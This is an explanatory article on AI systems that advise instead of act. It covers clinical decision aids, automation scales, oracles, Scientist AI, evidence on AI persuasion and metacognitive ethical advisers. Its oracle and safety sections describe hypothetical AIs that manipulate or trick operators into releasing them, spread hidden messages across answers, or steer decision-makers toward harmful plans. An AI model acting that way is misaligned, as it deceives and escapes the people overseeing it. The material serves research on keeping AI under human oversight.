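# AI agents that advise rather than act

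## What an advisory agent is

An advisory AI agent is a software system that offers a recommendation, critique, question or warning about a choice, but leaves the decision-maker to make the choice and carry it out. The decision-maker may be a person or another AI system. Pilots and intensive-care staff have used computerised decision aids for decades. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose, have extended the practice to almost any subject.

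The same model can often act as well as give advice if it has access to a browser, a payment account or a hospital's ordering system. A delegate is an AI system that decides and acts on someone's behalf without approval at each step.

Three kinds of adviser matter most at present. Chatbots answer people who ask what to do about a job offer, a rash or a quarrel with a sister. Clinical decision support software applies medical rules or a statistical model to a patient's record and shows the clinician an alert or a suggested treatment. The third kind is a model that advises another AI agent. With the feature documented in Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a cheaper model can consult a stronger one in the middle of a long task. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the stronger model returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and never uses tools itself. The cheaper model is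 an executor, meaning a decision-maker that is itself an AI agent, has its own tools and consults an adviser as it works.

A system that only advises can still count as an agent if agency is a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: representing the surroundings and its own state, pursuing goals, assigning expected values to the available options, choosing among them, planning and self-monitoring, learning from outcomes that differ from expectation, and doing all this without outside control. An adviser can have most of these to a high degree, though it does not act on the world directly. One of their examples is a guidance system in smart glasses, which gives the wearer an instruction, registers what the wearer then does and adapts the next instruction,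 while the wearer does all the physical work. "Advisory" describes how a system affects the world, and both simple and very capable systems can be advisory.

### A clinician chooses a drug

Suppose a clinician is treating an elderly woman for a bladder infection. The patient has poor kidney function and a recorded penicillin allergy, and several antibiotics might work. A computer system with access to her record could have anything from a very small role in choosing the antibiotic to full control of the choice.

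The least active kind of advisory system only provides information. When a clinician opens a patient's record, it shows the latest kidney test beside the dosing limits of the usual drugs. The clinician starts the exchange and makes the decision, and the system takes no action that anyone would need to stop. A slightly more active system asks a question, such as what happened when the patient took penicillin. Some patients recorded as allergic to penicillin had an upset stomach rather than an allergic reaction, so the answer can make a whole family of drugs available again. Here the system starts the exchange but proposes nothing, and the clinician still decides and may leave the question unanswered.

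With criticism the clinician goes first. She enters a plan to give nitrofurantoin, a common drug for such infections, and before the order leaves her screen the system objects that too little nitrofurantoin reaches the urine when the kidneys filter slowly. She can change the plan or keep it. (Some hospital software blocks certain orders altogether. On those orders it has stopped advising, because the power to stop has passed to the machine.)

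When the system recommends, it starts the exchange by naming a drug, such as a single dose of fosfomycin, and giving its reasons. The clinician can accept, alter or ignore the suggestion. The system may also prepare the order, filling in the drug, dose and instructions so that the clinician only has to sign. Signing is then less trouble than writing a different order, but the clinician still makes the decision and can stop the order by leaving it unsigned.

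A more autonomous system places the order unless someone stops it. It notifies the clinician, waits perhaps ten minutes, then forwards the order to the pharmacy. The system initiates the order and makes the decision, but the clinician can veto it before the time runs out. The most autonomous system also initiates and decides, but it places the order without waiting, and the clinician learns of it afterwards, if at all. She can cancel it only if the patient has not yet taken the dose.

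The cases in this series divide according to what happens if an emergency pulls the clinician out of the room before she responds. In every case up to and including the prepared order, the patient gets no drug, which may itself do harm because the infection goes untreated. In the last two, the patient gets the drug. The system is therefore an adviser up to and including the prepared order, and a delegate in the last two cases, where the clinician's silence counts as consent.

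The other end of the series is less clear-cut. A kidney test result is hardly advice when it only sits in the record, but it becomes a warning when it appears in red beside the order form as the prescriber selects nitrofurantoin.

There are good reasons to want a delegate. Chai and Railton give the example of driverless cars, which must avoid accidents in less time than it takes to consult anyone. But many decisions, such as treating a bladder infection with an antibiotic, leave time for a second opinion.

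### The levels of automation

Engineers were classifying arrangements of this kind long before language models existed. *Automation*, a textbook chapter on human-computer interaction, uses the usual term, task allocation, for deciding which tasks go to the user, which go to the system, and how much to automate at all. The best-known scheme is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how operators control undersea vehicles from a distance and how that control changes with the degree of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000 in the form that later writers mostly use. The table paraphrases the 2000 version and puts the drug example beside it.

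| Level | What the computer does | The bladder infection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clinician works unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A list of every antibiotic for the infection |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The two or three that suit weak kidneys |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A recommendation of fosfomycin |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | An order that goes out on signature |
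| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | An order that goes out after ten minutes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | An order already placed, with a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | An order the clinician finds if she looks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | An order with a notice at the system's discretion |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | An order she can neither see coming nor affect |

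The scale makes its finest distinctions where the computer has the most power. At levels 7 to 10 the computer places the order itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much the clinician finds out. The scale is cruder for advice. From level 2 upwards the computer always produces options or acts on them, so the scale has no level for a system that asks the clinician questions, or for one that waits for the clinician's plan and then critiques it.

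A single number also combines functions that can be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore assigned separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a course of action and carrying it out. For example, a system might collect every test result, calculate the safe dose and recommend one drug, but have no access to the ordering software. It would be highly automated in the first two functions, at level 4 in the third and not automated in the fourth. Many advisers follow roughly this pattern, which is how a system can do most of the work of reaching a decision and still be an adviser.

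*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same scale but picks out only three arrangements, which differ in kind, for an experiment on bargaining with AI help. The "Advisor" proposes a move and the person decides. The "Coach" waits for the person to propose a move and criticises it before it takes effect. The "Delegate" decides and acts while the person observes. The Advisor and the Coach both leave the final decision to the person, so both are advisers in the ordinary sense.

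In the hospital, the recommendation and the prepared order are proposals. The question fits best with the critique, since both address the clinician's own thinking. The two remaining cases, in which the system places the order, belong to the Delegate. This includes the order with a ten-minute veto, since Zhu and colleagues suggest "delegation with veto windows" as a design for future systems.

They also match the split to products on the market. The Coach corresponds to study features such as Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode, which prompt the user to reason first and then give feedback. The Delegate corresponds to products such as ChatGPT Agent, which take actions without asking at each step. The ordinary chatbot is their Advisor, because the user can accept, edit or discard whatever it produces. That last match is a little loose, because chatbot users start the exchange themselves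 and can turn the Advisor into a Coach with one message, for example by pasting in a draft resignation letter and asking what is wrong with it.

All three arrangements in the experiment used the same underlying model. Programming agents offer a similar choice. Claude Code, which Zhu and colleagues cite, can draw up a plan, ask before each edit or edit automatically. Whether a system is an adviser therefore depends on the permissions and procedures around the model, not on how capable the model is. Sometimes it depends on a setting that the user can change in a second.

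### Reliance and override

A decision-maker relies on advice by acting on it. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when the clinician signs for an unsuitable drug because the order was ready on the screen. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when she dismisses an important warning after dismissing many pointless ones.

Writing about automation in general in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished "misuse", or over-reliance, from "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have helped. They warned that misuse can lead to monitoring failures and skewed decisions. One such skew, which psychologists call automation bias, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct.

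A decision-maker can agree with advice without relying on it. If a clinician had already chosen the antibiotic fosfomycin before the recommendation appeared, the hospital's log will show an accepted suggestion even though the advice made no difference. The log doesn't measure uptake, which is whether the advice a decision-maker receives changes what she does.

Overriding advice means rejecting or changing it, so that the advised action does not happen as proposed. A clinician overrides a recommendation by closing its window or by signing for half the recommended dose. An override may protect the patient from a bad suggestion or deprive her of a good one, so a hospital can't learn much about its software or staff from a count of overrides unless it also records which suggestions were right.

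### Bias and self-monitoring

For an adviser, a bias is a systematic departure from the reasoning a task requires. Suppose a system that recommends drugs considers only what is in a patient's medical record. If the patient also takes a medicine that another hospital prescribed and the record omits it, the system will recommend a drug as though she did not take that medicine. Because the system treats every patient's record as complete, this is a bias rather than an isolated error, such as a single wrong dose. Clinicians are also prone to this bias.

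Self-monitoring, which psychologists call metacognition, means that an agent tracks and corrects its own reasoning. An agent is reasoning about the task when it concludes that nitrofurantoin is a poor choice for a patient with weak kidneys. It is monitoring its reasoning when it notices that it checked for interactions only with the medicines on file, and that the patient may take others. It can then correct its recommendation and tell the clinician, who may also have relied only on the record.

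Writers on AI agents use the word in more than one way. Chai and Railton's list puts self-monitoring in the same entry as planning, with the emphasis on carrying a sequence of actions through to a goal. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a category closer to the meaning above, called "reflecting", in which an agent examines its own process. The paper sorts the behaviour in published descriptions of AI agents into ten kinds of action, including reflecting, reasoning, deciding (committing to an option) and executing (carrying it out). The scheme therefore also separates the stages that an adviser and a decision-maker divide between them.

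In the descriptions that Gao and colleagues collected, reflecting mostly meant thinking about past behaviour, and less often fixing it. They also used software to label the work logs of three agents. Reflecting made up between 0.8 and 4.7 per cent of the labelled passages, while executing made up roughly 17 to 30 per cent. The agents came from papers from 2023 to 2025 and were solving mathematics and programming problems, so the figures are a poor guide to the newest models or to advisers. A passage of written reflection also doesn't prove that the agent checked anything.

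### What the division of labour leaves open

Once one party does the reasoning and another acts, three questions arise that a clinician working alone would hardly need to ask.

The adviser may not be able to judge its own reasoning. The clinician sees the word "fosfomycin" and a few lines of explanation. If the system cannot detect that it ignored everything outside the record, she will not learn this from the explanation, however fluent it is.

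The clinician can usually overrule the agent's advice. But the patient may also refuse the drug, and a hospital may forbid junior doctors to depart from certain recommendations. When the decision-maker is an executor, it may act on the advice without any person reading it first.

If the patient has a bad reaction, it is unclear who is responsible. The system did most of the reasoning but did not place the order. The clinician signed the order, the hospital bought the software, and a company built it.

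## How advice differs from action

If the clinician leaves the room before responding and the patient gets the drug anyway, the system has acted and not advised. That test is a good start, but it misses some cases. A system might wait for the clinician's signature and still leave her little choice, because the hospital disciplines staff who depart from its recommendations, or because the system picks whatever wording is most likely to make her sign. A fuller definition has three conditions. An output is advice if:

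1. it affects the world only through another agent's choice;
2. that agent can refuse it at tolerable cost; and
3. the adviser does not select it for its effect on whether the other agent will follow it.

The other agent is the decision-maker.

### Orders, defaults and persuasion

An order also works through somebody's choice, but it comes with a penalty for refusing. The same words, "Give fosfomycin", are advice in a drug handbook and an order from a superior who can end a junior doctor's contract. The only consequences that matter here are those that somebody attaches to the refusal. A patient who declines an operation may die of her disease, yet the surgeon has only advised her, because the disease would be just as dangerous if the surgeon had said nothing. How much of a burden on refusing is tolerable is a matter of judgement. Typing a line of explanation is tolerable, but defending every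 refusal before a committee probably isn't, at least for a decision that comes up twenty times a day.

A default takes effect when nobody chooses. A pension scheme that enrols new staff unless they object may serve them well, but it does not depend on their choice, because it also enrols people who never thought about it.

Persuasion is harder to separate from advice, because good advice also affects decisions. A clear account of why nitrofurantoin works badly in patients with weak kidneys will make a clinician more likely to drop it. The difference is that a persuader chooses her words for their effect on the listener's decision, though everything she says may be true and the listener may benefit from hearing it. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the decision-maker's inclinations change while the facts about her options stay the same. If the clinician takes a dislike to fosfomycin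 after one bad experience, an adviser will still recommend it when it is the best drug, while a persuader will recommend a different drug or change how she argues for this one.

An adviser can still take human weakness into account. A course of tablets four times a day works only if the patient remembers to take them, so a good adviser may prefer a single dose. Forgetfulness affects how well a plan works after the patient accepts it, whereas the condition on selection concerns whether she accepts it. In practice, forgetfulness and unwillingness can be hard to tell apart, since a patient who says she can't manage four tablets a day may simply not want to take them.

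### Four hard cases

Suppose the hospital's system applies its recommendation unless the clinician cancels it within a day. A day is far longer than ten minutes and makes refusal easy. But the order still goes through if she is ill, on leave or behind with her messages, so the system is a delegate. It stays at level 6 on the ten-level automation scale however long the window is. Sometimes she will read the recommendation and deliberately let it stand, and then the outcome does depend on her choice, but the hospital's records will look the same as if she had never read it.

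Another clinician accepts 99 of every 100 recommendations. Under the definition, the system is still an adviser as long as she could have refused any of them without much trouble. Whoever controls the recommendations controls almost all the outcomes, but the cause may lie in the clinician's habits. The same software would have less influence if a more careful colleague took over the shift. The opposing view is that a choice which nearly always goes one way is a choice in name only, and the European Union's highest court reasoned along similar lines about credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

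Forecasts raise a different problem because people act on them and so change the outcome being forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a small example in which an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, predicts the profits of fictional companies. Once a forecast is public, a company earns 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the forecast figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6 (4.2 plus 3.6). For this company, the only public forecast that would come true is 10.5.

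A forecast of this kind can still be advice, because it changes profits only through investors and customers, who are free to ignore it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. This becomes a problem when several different answers would come true if announced. Depositors may empty a bank by Friday if a trusted forecaster announces that they will, or leave their money where it is if it announces that instead. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster needs some other basis for choosing between them, and its choice can determine whether the bank survives. A forecaster that chooses according to what it would like depositors to do is steering them, even though it tells no lies. The paper proposes that the oracle answer with a set of values instead of picking one.

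Code is the fourth hard case, because a script is advice only to the extent that the user understands what it will do. Suppose a programmer asks how to free disk space and the model returns a one-line command. If she reads it, understands it and runs it, she has made much the same choice as a clinician who signs a prepared order. But if the model returns a 600-line script that she runs without reading, and it deletes the only copy of a database, she did not choose that deletion, even though she chose to free disk space.

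If a program automatically runs whatever a model returns, nobody decides whether to act on the output, so it makes no difference that the model only writes text. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how a user could turn a pure question-answering system into an agent this way. The user's software repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out each answer and adds the new observations to the next question. Such a loop makes no decisions of its own, unlike an executor that can evaluate a piece of code and decline to run it.

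### The planning oracle

An adviser and a persuader will often recommend the same thing, so it is hard to check from outside whether an adviser chooses its advice by how likely people are to follow it. The planning oracle is a hypothetical design that shows where the two differ. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, starts from a standard agent, which observes the world, builds a model of it, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses among them by the value of their consequences and carries out its choice. The planning oracle instead ranks plans by how well they would turn out if people decided to carry them out. It does not estimate how likely people are to do so, or try to make it more likely.

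Let U be the value of the outcome and do(π) the act of presenting plan π. The standard agent presents the plan with the highest E[U | do(π)], the expected value of the outcome if it presents π. The planning oracle presents the plan with the highest E[U | do(π), people carry out π].

Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the decision-maker carries it out, plan B is worth 6, and refusal is worth 0. She would adopt A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.9.

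| Proposal | Worth if carried out | Chance of adoption | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, plainly described | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Plan B | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Plan A, with a more persuasive case | 10 | 0.7 | 7 |

The oracle proposes A because it judges each plan by its worth. An agent that maximises expected results proposes B, which has an expected result of 5.4, compared with 4 for A. If that agent can also choose how to present a plan, it may do better by proposing A and persuading the decision-maker to adopt it. The 0.7 in the last row is only an illustration, since any presentation that raises A's chance of adoption above 0.54 gives A the higher expected result.

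The agent need not say anything false in either case. Plan B is worth 6, and the decision-maker may never hear that there was a better plan. Now suppose she becomes more willing to accept A without any help from the agent, and its chance of adoption rises to 0.6. Neither plan has changed, but the agent switches from B to A because 6 is more than 5.4, while the oracle proposes A throughout.

Because of this indifference, an oracle that makes one proposal and stops gets an average result of 4, which is worse than the agent's 5.4. However, the oracle can offer its whole ranking. If the decision-maker turns down A and is then as likely as before to accept B, the average result is 4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 6, or 7.24. Much of the loss therefore comes from making a single proposal, and an adviser can avoid it by also showing the runner-up.

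A planning oracle can still be dangerous. It has no reason to manipulate the person who asked, but the plan it ranks highest may involve manipulating somebody else. If U leaves out something people care about, the highest-ranked plan may sacrifice it.

Limiting an ordinary agent to text does not make it a planning oracle. According to Arbital, the text is the agent's "motor channel", and the people who read it are part of the environment that the agent tries to optimise.

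### Tool AI, oracles and the Scientist AI

Several writers have proposed building AI that advises instead of acting. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did so in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part where he criticises the institute for neglecting the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. On his account, both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user a summary of the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best and leaves the driver to take it or ask for another.

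*Tools versus agents* applies the distinction to an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If the AI ranked killing everyone first, an agent would carry out that plan, while a tool would only put it at the top of a list, where the reader would presumably reject it and consider the next one.

That reassurance depends on the summary. Karnofsky wants it to be transparent and user-friendly, and to cover the likely consequences and the alternatives. But any summary leaves things out, and it might omit the consequence the reader would mind most.

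Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape its confinement, and can give at least one answer that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. They offer two designs meant to be safe even under these assumptions.

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually, the operators shut it down with a reward of zero before they read what it has written. On rare occasions, called erasures, they never see the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happens in the world. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity being estimated, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score for an honest estimate. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing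 by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when there are any. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram in which no path runs from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward.

The design gives up some accuracy. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on their fictional companies, its error fell to zero in erasures, when nobody saw the forecasts. It did not fall to zero when the public saw them, because the network was predicting what profits would be if the forecasts stayed hidden. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, as when a town reads a flood forecast and builds a wall. A more serious limit is that somebody must be able to score the answer. To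 learn from the oracle whether a treatment works, doctors have to test it whenever an erasure occurs.

The low-bandwidth oracle still has a motive to manipulate, but it lacks the means because it can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, such as yes and no or the names of companies on a stock exchange. Its reward must depend on one answer at a time, or the oracle might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. For questions without a clear right answer, such as which research project to fund, the paper suggests funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

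The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues is the most ambitious of these proposals, because it is meant to have no goals. According to their 2025 paper, an AI system becomes dangerous as an agent when it combines intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to it) and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. One part of it generates theories that explain the data, and another estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true, averaging over the theories that fit. The system keeps no memory between questions. It treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, which leaves open whether it is true.

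*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of the part of an AI system that makes predictions. This predictor is trained on a fixed set of data, and the consequences of using its predictions never affect its training. The paper calls such a predictor "disinterested", which is close to the selection condition in the definition of advice. To be dangerous, the predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such predictors are extremely rare among those that training might produce, and that nothing in training favours them. From these and other assumptions, it proves that the risk of getting one is small. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse, and the method for turning ordinary text into suitable training data is so far only a list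 of requirements.

Bengio and colleagues also want the Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail on other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will do harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Although its predictor only answers questions, the system would then be acting rather than advising, as hospital software does when it blocks an order outright.

### The argument that advice is safer

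All these proposals rely on the idea that a bad plan does no harm until somebody adopts it. Suppose one plan in a hundred is harmful. An agent that carries out its own plans does harm one time in a hundred. If a decision-maker checks the plans first and catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, only one plan in a thousand does harm. The check works that well only if she can evaluate the advice, she has enough time and other sources of advice, and the adviser isn't manipulating her.

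Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A driver can see that a suggested route ends in the right town, and a clinician can look up a dose. A plan is much harder to evaluate when the AI's summary leaves out the case against it. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, raises this worry in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and adds that people check less as they come to trust a system.

His example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, he says, teams were increasingly losing because of the human partner's mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Chess may make programs look more capable than they are in other fields, since its rules are fixed and the program sees the whole position. In medicine, for example, a program that works from a patient's record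 lacks much of what a clinician can learn by talking to the patient.

People have little time to review advice when decisions must be made quickly. Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision. As long as she remains, improving the program can at most double its speed. He also reports signs that the pressure of work was leading the US Air Force's drone overseers to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. People can also lose the alternatives to following advice. If a hospital no longer employs anyone who can choose an antibiotic unaided, it can refuse its software's suggestion only by leaving the patient without a drug.

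Steering would do more damage than either of these because it can make the decision-maker least likely to catch the plans she most needs to catch. If she is merely tired, she misses harmful plans at random, but an adviser that is trying to get a harmful plan adopted will argue hardest for that one. The adviser's interests may also differ from hers in more ordinary ways, which economists study as the problem of the biased adviser.

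### How well AI can steer people

There is now good evidence on how much AI systems can change people's views when they try. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading language models, and participants were not told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash bonuses.

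The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The models beat them by a further 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. In the last experiment, the models competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

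The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the two were equally persuasive. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

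The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so the results show what AI can do rather than what an adviser does when somebody asks it for help. The topics were public policy and a very small donation, and the conversation partners were strangers. People may be harder to persuade about their own health or money, or easier, since they have asked for guidance. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But people can't take back a donation when their enthusiasm wears off, and they can't undo most of the decisions they take advice about.

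The finding about accuracy matters more to the safety argument than the models' victory over the debaters. If people can't tell true claims from false ones in a fluent conversation, their ability to evaluate advice gives them little protection against an adviser that steers them. Reading the transcript wouldn't help much either, because the models persuaded people by supplying information, which is also what a good adviser does. Protection has to come from how developers build and train the adviser. Limiting the length and speed of its messages would help a little, as the low-bandwidth oracle's short list does, but the slowed-down models were still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

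As Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Winning approval isn't the same as getting people to obey, but a model trained this way has still learned to choose its words partly for their effect on the reader. An ordinary chatbot may therefore fall somewhat short of the definition of an adviser even when nobody has told it to persuade.

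### The pressure to let advisers act

Gwern's main objection is that advisers, however safe, will lose out to agents. One of his two reasons is economic. Customers want results, and advice is only a means to them. As a program improves, the person who approves its suggestions becomes the slowest and most error-prone step, so competitors who remove that person gain an advantage.

The other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it is given. Chai and Railton similarly describe action as a primary way of learning, and they cite AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool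 at anything, because it can always decline to act and just answer questions.

The proof concerns performance and does not guarantee that an agent able to confine itself to answering questions will do so. Some of the benefits of choosing may also be available without an agent. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scientist AI should work out which experiment would best distinguish between rival theories, and that people should then decide whether to run it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the system's main methods at the scale of the leading models, so it is unknown whether it could keep pace with agents. They offer no technical answer to the economic pressure and call for regulation and international treaties.

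The economic pressure to remove the human also varies. If a trading program spends half its time waiting for its supervisor, removing her doubles its speed. A clinician who takes a minute to consider a prescription causes almost no delay in treating an illness that lasts for days. Removing her would save that minute, but she is the only person in the process who can ask the patient about past reactions to penicillin.

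## How an agent that monitors its own reasoning could advise others

People sometimes act against their own values because they overlook something they would have cared about. An agent that could catch this mistake in its own reasoning might be able to warn someone else who was about to make it. *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (Kennedy, 2022) proposes a research programme for building advisers on this idea. It focuses on the value-action gap, a mismatch between what people value and what they do. For example, many people who think flying is bad for the environment still take short flights because they are cheap or convenient, and a company that promises to respect all its employees may do nothing about bullying. The paper reports no experiments.

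### Object level and meta level

The plan divides an agent's reasoning into two levels. The agent reasons about the task at the object level and monitors its own reasoning at the meta level, for example by correcting an error or recognising that it doesn't know enough.

Psychologists have used this division to explain human memory. When someone tries to remember a name, the object level searches for it, while the meta level uses information from the search to judge how close it is to succeeding and decide whether it should go on. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) turns this theory into algorithms that might improve language models. Many current systems write an answer first and check it afterwards. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that a model that begins with a poor approach seldom recovers, which reduces accuracy by roughly 20 per cent. They therefore want the model to judge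 how hard a task is and choose a strategy before it starts to answer. They have not tested the proposal.

*Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) starts from a design in which the two levels are parts of a computer program. The object level has sensors for the outside world and a model of how that world works. The meta level has internal sensors, which read a log of what the object level has done, and a model of how the object level normally behaves. A robot's object level might predict that putting a red block on a blue one will cover the top of the blue one. Its meta level might predict that the robot will get confused, because it knows little about blocks. The meta level checks for reasoning that has gone off course, perhaps because of a distraction, and for signs that the robot's knowledge doesn't fit the situation. For example, if the robot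 can't lift a teacup because the cup is stuck to the table, it has something to learn about that cup or that table.

In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent use the same machinery to do a task and to monitor its own reasoning, with no separate component for the monitoring. The agent monitors itself whenever the information it is reasoning about concerns its own processing and not just the task. One of their examples is a one-armed robot that opens and closes the refrigerator door for every item as it puts away leftovers. When its instructor tells it to do better, it reviews a record of its actions, finds that it keeps closing the door only to reopen it, and learns to leave the door open until it has finished. The robot could have found this mistake by itself, but it started looking only after the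 instructor's remark. An adviser might likewise prompt a decision-maker to look for mistakes in their own reasoning.

### From M0 to M4

Kennedy labels her models M0 to M4. M0 follows the decision process the task requires, without bias. For a public policy decision, that process might include thinking through the consequences for vulnerable groups. M1 is a biased agent whose self-monitoring is missing or ineffective. M2 has the same biases, but it can compare its reasoning with M0 and correct it. M3 is an M2 that uses this ability to advise an M1, and M4 is an M3 adapted to advise people. Each step comes with a research question.

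| Model | What it is | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | The required decision process | Part of the question for M2, since M2 needs a precise standard to compare itself with |
| M1 | A biased agent without effective self-monitoring | How can researchers model biases in a form that is easy to change and that the people concerned can understand? |
| M2 | The same agent, able to correct itself by comparison with M0 | How can a biased agent gain the ability to reason about its biases and counteract them? |
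| M3 | An M2 that advises an M1 | How far can a self-correcting agent become one that advises another agent by explaining its own reasoning? |
| M4 | An M3 adapted to advise people | How far can an agent that advises a simulated agent be turned into one that advises people? |

Kennedy builds biases into the agent to develop a method of correction that works inside a reasoner that makes mistakes, as people do. M1 also provides a rough model of the person whom M4 will eventually advise.

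M2 only has to meet M0's requirements, so it does not need to reach the best possible decision or copy M0 step by step. Some shortcuts are useful, particularly when there is little time and a small error would do no harm.

The work would begin in computer simulations. Kennedy recommends starting with agents that have a crude version of every part of the design, then improving the parts one at a time. In the last stage, a person takes over M1's role, perhaps still in a simulated scenario, and researchers test whether the adviser draws attention to what people overlook. If M1 is a poor model of the people who replace it, the researchers return to the first stage and revise M1.

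### A manager decides where to cut

Kennedy gives the example of managers who have to change employees' workloads or make some employees redundant. The managers respect their staff and want to decide ethically, but under pressure they rely mainly on fast, intuitive thinking, which responds only to the information directly available. They therefore neglect employees who are out of view, which psychologists call availability bias. In a simulation, the managers would give priority to whatever other managers had raised in meetings and might temporarily forget their ethical values.

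Kennedy does not specify the options, so suppose a warehouse manager has to save £12,000 a month. Her six night packers and 60 day staff each earn £2,000 a month. She can make the night packers redundant or cut the day staff's hours and pay by a tenth. The company values fairness and has a rule that no team should take a second cut while another has taken none. In Kennedy's terms, the rule is a norm, meaning a specific interpretation of a value.

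| Option | Arguments in view | What the manager leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Make the night team redundant | It saves £12,000 a month, it is quick to arrange, and nobody at the managers' meeting objected | Six people lose their jobs, and the team already lost its night bonus last year |
| Cut the day staff's hours | It saves £12,000 a month, but it needs new rotas, and the day supervisors objected at the meeting | Nobody loses a job, and the day staff took no cut last year |

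M1 chooses redundancy because every argument it has considered about the night team supports it. M2 is about to make the same choice when its meta level compares the log of its reasoning with M0. M0 requires the agent to consider everyone the decision affects and to check each option against the company's norms. The meta level finds that all the arguments came from a meeting where nobody represented the night team, and that the agent never checked the rule about second cuts.

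M2 pauses the decision, checks the night team's file and finds last year's cut. Redundancy would break the rule. In Kennedy's design, the agent immediately rejects any option that violates an ethical norm, whatever the arguments for it, so M2 chooses shorter hours for the day staff.

M3 goes through the same steps and then advises M1. It might write, "I first preferred to make the night team redundant, because that saved enough money and nobody had objected. Then I saw that I had left out everyone who wasn't at the meeting. The night team lost its bonus last year and the day staff have had no cut, so our rule excludes making the night team redundant. I suggest cutting the day staff's hours instead."

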